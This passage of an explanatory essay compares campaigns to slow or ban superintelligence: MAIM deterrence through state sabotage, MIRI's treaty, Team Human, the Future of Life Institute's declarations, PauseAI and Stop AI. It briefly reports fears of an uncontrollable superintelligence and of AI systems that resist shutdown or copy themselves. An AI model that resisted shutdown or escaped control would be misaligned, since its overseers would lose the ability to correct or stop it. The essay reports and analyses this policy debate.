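Signatories did not have to accept any particular probability, date, remedy or account of how AI would kill people. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, spoke of "numerous pathways" to disaster, including people using AI to make biological weapons. Someone could therefore reject everything Yudkowsky believes about alignment, or think extinction very unlikely, and still sign. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is enough to justify making the risk a global priority.

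The statement's vagueness also limited its effect, since the heads of the three companies could sign it and go on building AI. But it had some influence in China, where MIRI most needs influence because its treaty could not work without that country. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an international affairs research organisation, found that senior Chinese figures' involvement in the statement and in the international AI summit held in Britain the same year helped to make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though economic growth still came first.

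### Deterring a bid for superintelligence

Hendrycks later proposed a strategy that does not require governments to trust one another. He described it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

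They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, states threaten to wreck a rival's AI project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. A state might start with secret sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres, giving its rival a chance to back down at each step.

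Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such threats are credible. They say the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Their clearest example of a red line, an act that would justify sabotage, is fully automated AI research, in which a huge number of AIs design their successors without people.

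MIRI accepts much of this picture. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a world in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects "may be a default". MIRI's draft treaty would also let members attack a project trying to build superintelligence. The two strategies conflict mainly over how early states should step in. Deterrence lets countries keep making AI more capable until they approach the red line, while MIRI would stop them long before that.

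In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who helped write the draft treaty, explains the problem with waiting. The paper gives his own views, not necessarily the institute's. He thinks automated AI research is about the latest point at which anyone could react. AI would also take over the research gradually, so there might never be an obvious moment to attack. Events have since strengthened this objection. METR's November report suggests that automation is well under way at Anthropic, yet no government is known to have sabotaged a company because of it.

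A foreign government would also find it hard to tell how far the automation had gone. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

He also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined country. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and AI developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, but both projects continue at a slower pace. If sabotage took up a third of a project's working time, a year's work would take eighteen months. That delay may not deter a government that expects the project to let it rule the world, so its rivals might have to threaten something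 much worse, such as an attack on targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can be useful without completely stopping a project. It could steer a rival away from the riskiest methods and force the rival to spend money on protection. They say that in most forecasts, automated research takes months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also say that a red line does not have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no enemy has tested the threshold.

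The value of the extra time depends on what people do with it. Six months could be very valuable to someone who expects researchers to learn a lot from slightly weaker systems. MIRI thinks the delay would mostly postpone the disaster, and that a single failure of deterrence could be fatal.

Deterrence could also make it harder to improve security. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Christiano wants companies to secure their models and research secrets as soon as possible. But a company that kept out every foreign spy would prevent foreign governments from seeing whether it had crossed the red line. Inspections might solve this, though governments would have to agree to them.

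Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence would lead to such agreements. They doubt that suspicious rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless somebody could detect cheating and stop it. MIRI agrees, which is why its treaty includes inspections and the use of force. Threats could therefore push governments to negotiate a treaty, which would then replace the threats. Abecassis suggests starting with earlier red lines that are easier to monitor, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Red lines that early would amount to a halt enforced by threats.

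### Team Human and the demand to slow down

The Center for AI Safety now runs a mass campaign as well. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) announced Team Human on 13 October as a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI. YouTube creators lead it, among them the engineer Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt. Their channels have more than 300 million subscribers in total, though many people presumably subscribe to several. The Center plans to deliver the campaign's signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

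Team Human's only demand on its campaign website, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, is to "slow down AI". Under its plan, governments would track and guard specialised AI chips, the United States and China would agree on a speed limit, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance. MIRI would use many of the same tools to stop development altogether. But Team Human also joins calls for nobody to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree it is safe and the public agrees to go ahead, so its supporters could want anything from a modest delay to something close to MIRI's halt.

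They also have different reasons for signing. Human extinction comes last in a long list of dangers on the website, after fake content, scams, artists having to compete with copies of themselves, and children growing up with algorithms their parents did not choose. One creator signed because of the July attack on Hugging Face, another to protect the environment, and a third to fight misinformation.

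A call to slow down can also appeal to people who build AI. By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Such broad support makes the demand harder to dismiss as fringe. But because the support is so broad, a lawmaker who agrees to a "slowdown" could satisfy many supporters with something like Amodei's plan, under which companies would keep training better models.

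### The Future of Life Institute's widening case

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. Thousands of people signed, including Bengio and Elon Musk, but no leading company announced a pause in response. Yudkowsky did not sign because, as he wrote in his *TIME* article, he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

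In October 2025 the institute asked for much more. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with two conditions for lifting it:

- There must be "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
- There must be "strong public buy-in".

The first condition resembles MIRI's requirement that experts agree on how to align a superintelligence. That condition does not require anyone to think extinction is likely. If half of scientists put the risk at 10% and the other half put it close to zero, there would be no consensus that development was safe, and the ban would stay.

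MIRI's argument gives no reason for the second condition, public support. Even if researchers solved alignment beyond doubt, people might still refuse to let anyone build a superintelligence because they did not want to lose their work or hand such power to its owner. The Future of Life Institute would give them that choice, whereas MIRI mostly treats the problem as a technical one that further research could solve. The statement also leaves open how governments would enforce the ban, so someone could support the statement and still reject MIRI's limits on chips and research.

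The institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in early 2026, includes the same ban in a much broader programme. The campaigning group Ekō reproduces part of it in *Say No To Reckless AI*. The declaration's preamble warns of a "race to replace" people, first as creators, carers and companions, then in most jobs and decisions, with power passing to unaccountable institutions and their machines. Besides prohibiting superintelligence for now, the declaration calls for off switches on powerful AI and forbids systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. It also covers monopolies, children, personal liberty and companies' legal responsibility for harm.

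This programme attracted people who would be unlikely to join a campaign about alignment. The endorsers listed in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, are also listed. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, endorsed the declaration too, although MIRI will not soften its own message to win allies.

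Ekō's public appeal, *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), is mostly about surveillance, children, energy bills and billionaires. A person could sign because of any of these without considering whether an AI would resist being switched off. The worry about concentrated power assumes that somebody would control the technology, whereas MIRI thinks nobody could control a superintelligence. The two worries are still compatible, because people can lose their jobs to AIs that obey their owners before anyone builds an uncontrollable one.

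### ControlAI, PauseAI and Stop AI

Three smaller groups are devoted mainly to stopping or pausing advanced AI.

| Group | What it demands | How it campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | A ban on developing superintelligence | Briefs lawmakers, asks them to sign a public statement and helps members of the public write to them |
| PauseAI | A treaty to pause training of the most powerful general AI until developers can build it safely and under democratic control | Organises volunteers, lobbying and lawful protests |
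| Stop AI | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Uses non-violent civil disobedience, including blockades of OpenAI's offices |

ControlAI is the closest to MIRI in its reasoning. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, and his colleagues also argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that building one could kill everyone. Their 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposed preventing superintelligence for twenty years while people built the necessary institutions and science. They have concentrated on persuading politicians in private meetings, and more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed their campaign by the end of 2025.

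PauseAI's case for a pause relies on less of MIRI's argument. Supporters who think alignment may be fairly easy can still justify a pause by saying that developers have not shown their systems to be safe. PauseAI also campaigns about job losses and misuse. Both PauseAI and ControlAI endorsed the Pro-Human Declaration.

Stop AI wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, whereas MIRI wants humanity to build it eventually. MIRI's case is against present methods, so to justify a permanent ban, Stop AI also has to argue that no future method could be safe enough, or that people should not want a superintelligence even if it were safe. Wennerberg describes infighting and splinter groups, members who were arrested after chaining themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, and others who lived in homeless shelters so that they could devote themselves to the cause. Stop AI's posters read "AI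 WILL KILL US ALL", which expresses more certainty than even MIRI's published estimate.

### Whether the extinction message drives people away

MIRI is blunt because it believes a softened message would produce a weak law. Critics who share its concern worry that bluntness will prevent any law from passing. *Book Review*, from the AI policy news site Transformer, accepts that developers must at some point stop until they can make advanced AI safe. But the reviewer found Yudkowsky and Soares's book smug and hard to read, and thought it described their policies in the most shocking way possible. The reviewer points out that all international agreements ultimately rest on the threat of force, so the book had no need to dwell on bombing data centres.

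Some people do not believe that those who warn of extinction mean it. When Wennerberg asked at a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx why campaigners against extinction and campaigners against data centres had so little to do with each other, the audience laughed. Marx has called the idea of an AI apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products sound more powerful and distracts from ordinary harms. Wennerberg thinks the researchers are sincere, but finds it very strange to announce a sizeable chance of everyone's death in careful, clinical prose. He says nobody would accuse Stop AI's protesters of not believing what they say, though this is only his impression. Despite their dedication, the protesters have not yet attracted a large following.

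Polls are more encouraging for supporters of a ban. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely American voters. It found that 69% agreed, and 9% disagreed, that superintelligence should be prohibited until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, and 83% agreed that powerful AI needed an off switch. Team Human cites a later poll in which 68% backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Most voters therefore seem open to the idea of a ban. However, the Future of Life Institute had an interest in the result, and it asked people whether they agreed with an attractive principle without mentioning a ban's possible drawbacks.

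People can also support a ban without caring enough to vote for one. In a New York Times/Siena poll that let respondents give any answer, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important issue in their vote (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). Yet in an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). Respondents to the first poll had to name a single issue unprompted, while the NBC question mentioned AI. Someone who cares most about food prices can still count AI among several major concerns.

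The November 2026 midterm elections showed that anger about AI can win votes, at least locally. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on new data centres, according to *The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026). But in the exit polls Newton describes, voters were also fed up with petrol and grocery prices, the conflict with Iran and government corruption.

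Gage compares the groups that spent money on these elections. Two campaign groups that attacked the industry's political influence opposed ten candidates between them in the general election, and all ten lost. A third group, a network that got much of its money from Anthropic, warned of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The Democrats it supported won, and most of the Republicans lost. These results don't show that attacking powerful companies works better than warning of catastrophe, because party may explain them. Gage cautions that most of the ten losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives. Among the candidates the network supported, too, party predicted the result better than the network's support did. None of these groups campaigned for MIRI's halt, so the elections did not test MIRI's message.

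Opposition to data centres could still slow AI more than any warning about extinction has so far. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short-term moratoria that might affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity. These would not halt AI development, because companies could build elsewhere or find better algorithms. If people object mainly to the effect on their town or their electricity bills, a company might also win them over by paying for the power.

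Allies with more immediate concerns might therefore leave the coalition once they had what they wanted. Strong rules on chatbots for children, or on copying actors' voices, would do almost nothing to prevent superintelligence. MIRI's treaty, in turn, would do little for an actor whose voice had already been copied, because it would let people keep using most existing models. The Future of Life Institute responds by putting both sets of demands in one document. That makes a coalition possible, but lawmakers may find it easiest to bargain away the provisions that few voters put first, such as the ban on superintelligence.

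Some people in AI safety have the opposite worry, that an aroused public would do too much. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, disagrees with them in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks regulating AI too heavily would do tiny harm compared with regulating it too lightly, and that a society which stopped AI would be unlikely to forget about it forever. She compares the fear of never restarting to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. The comparison works best for someone who already believes AI is an urgent danger. A voter who puts the risk of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably worry more about the medicines that a long halt would delay.
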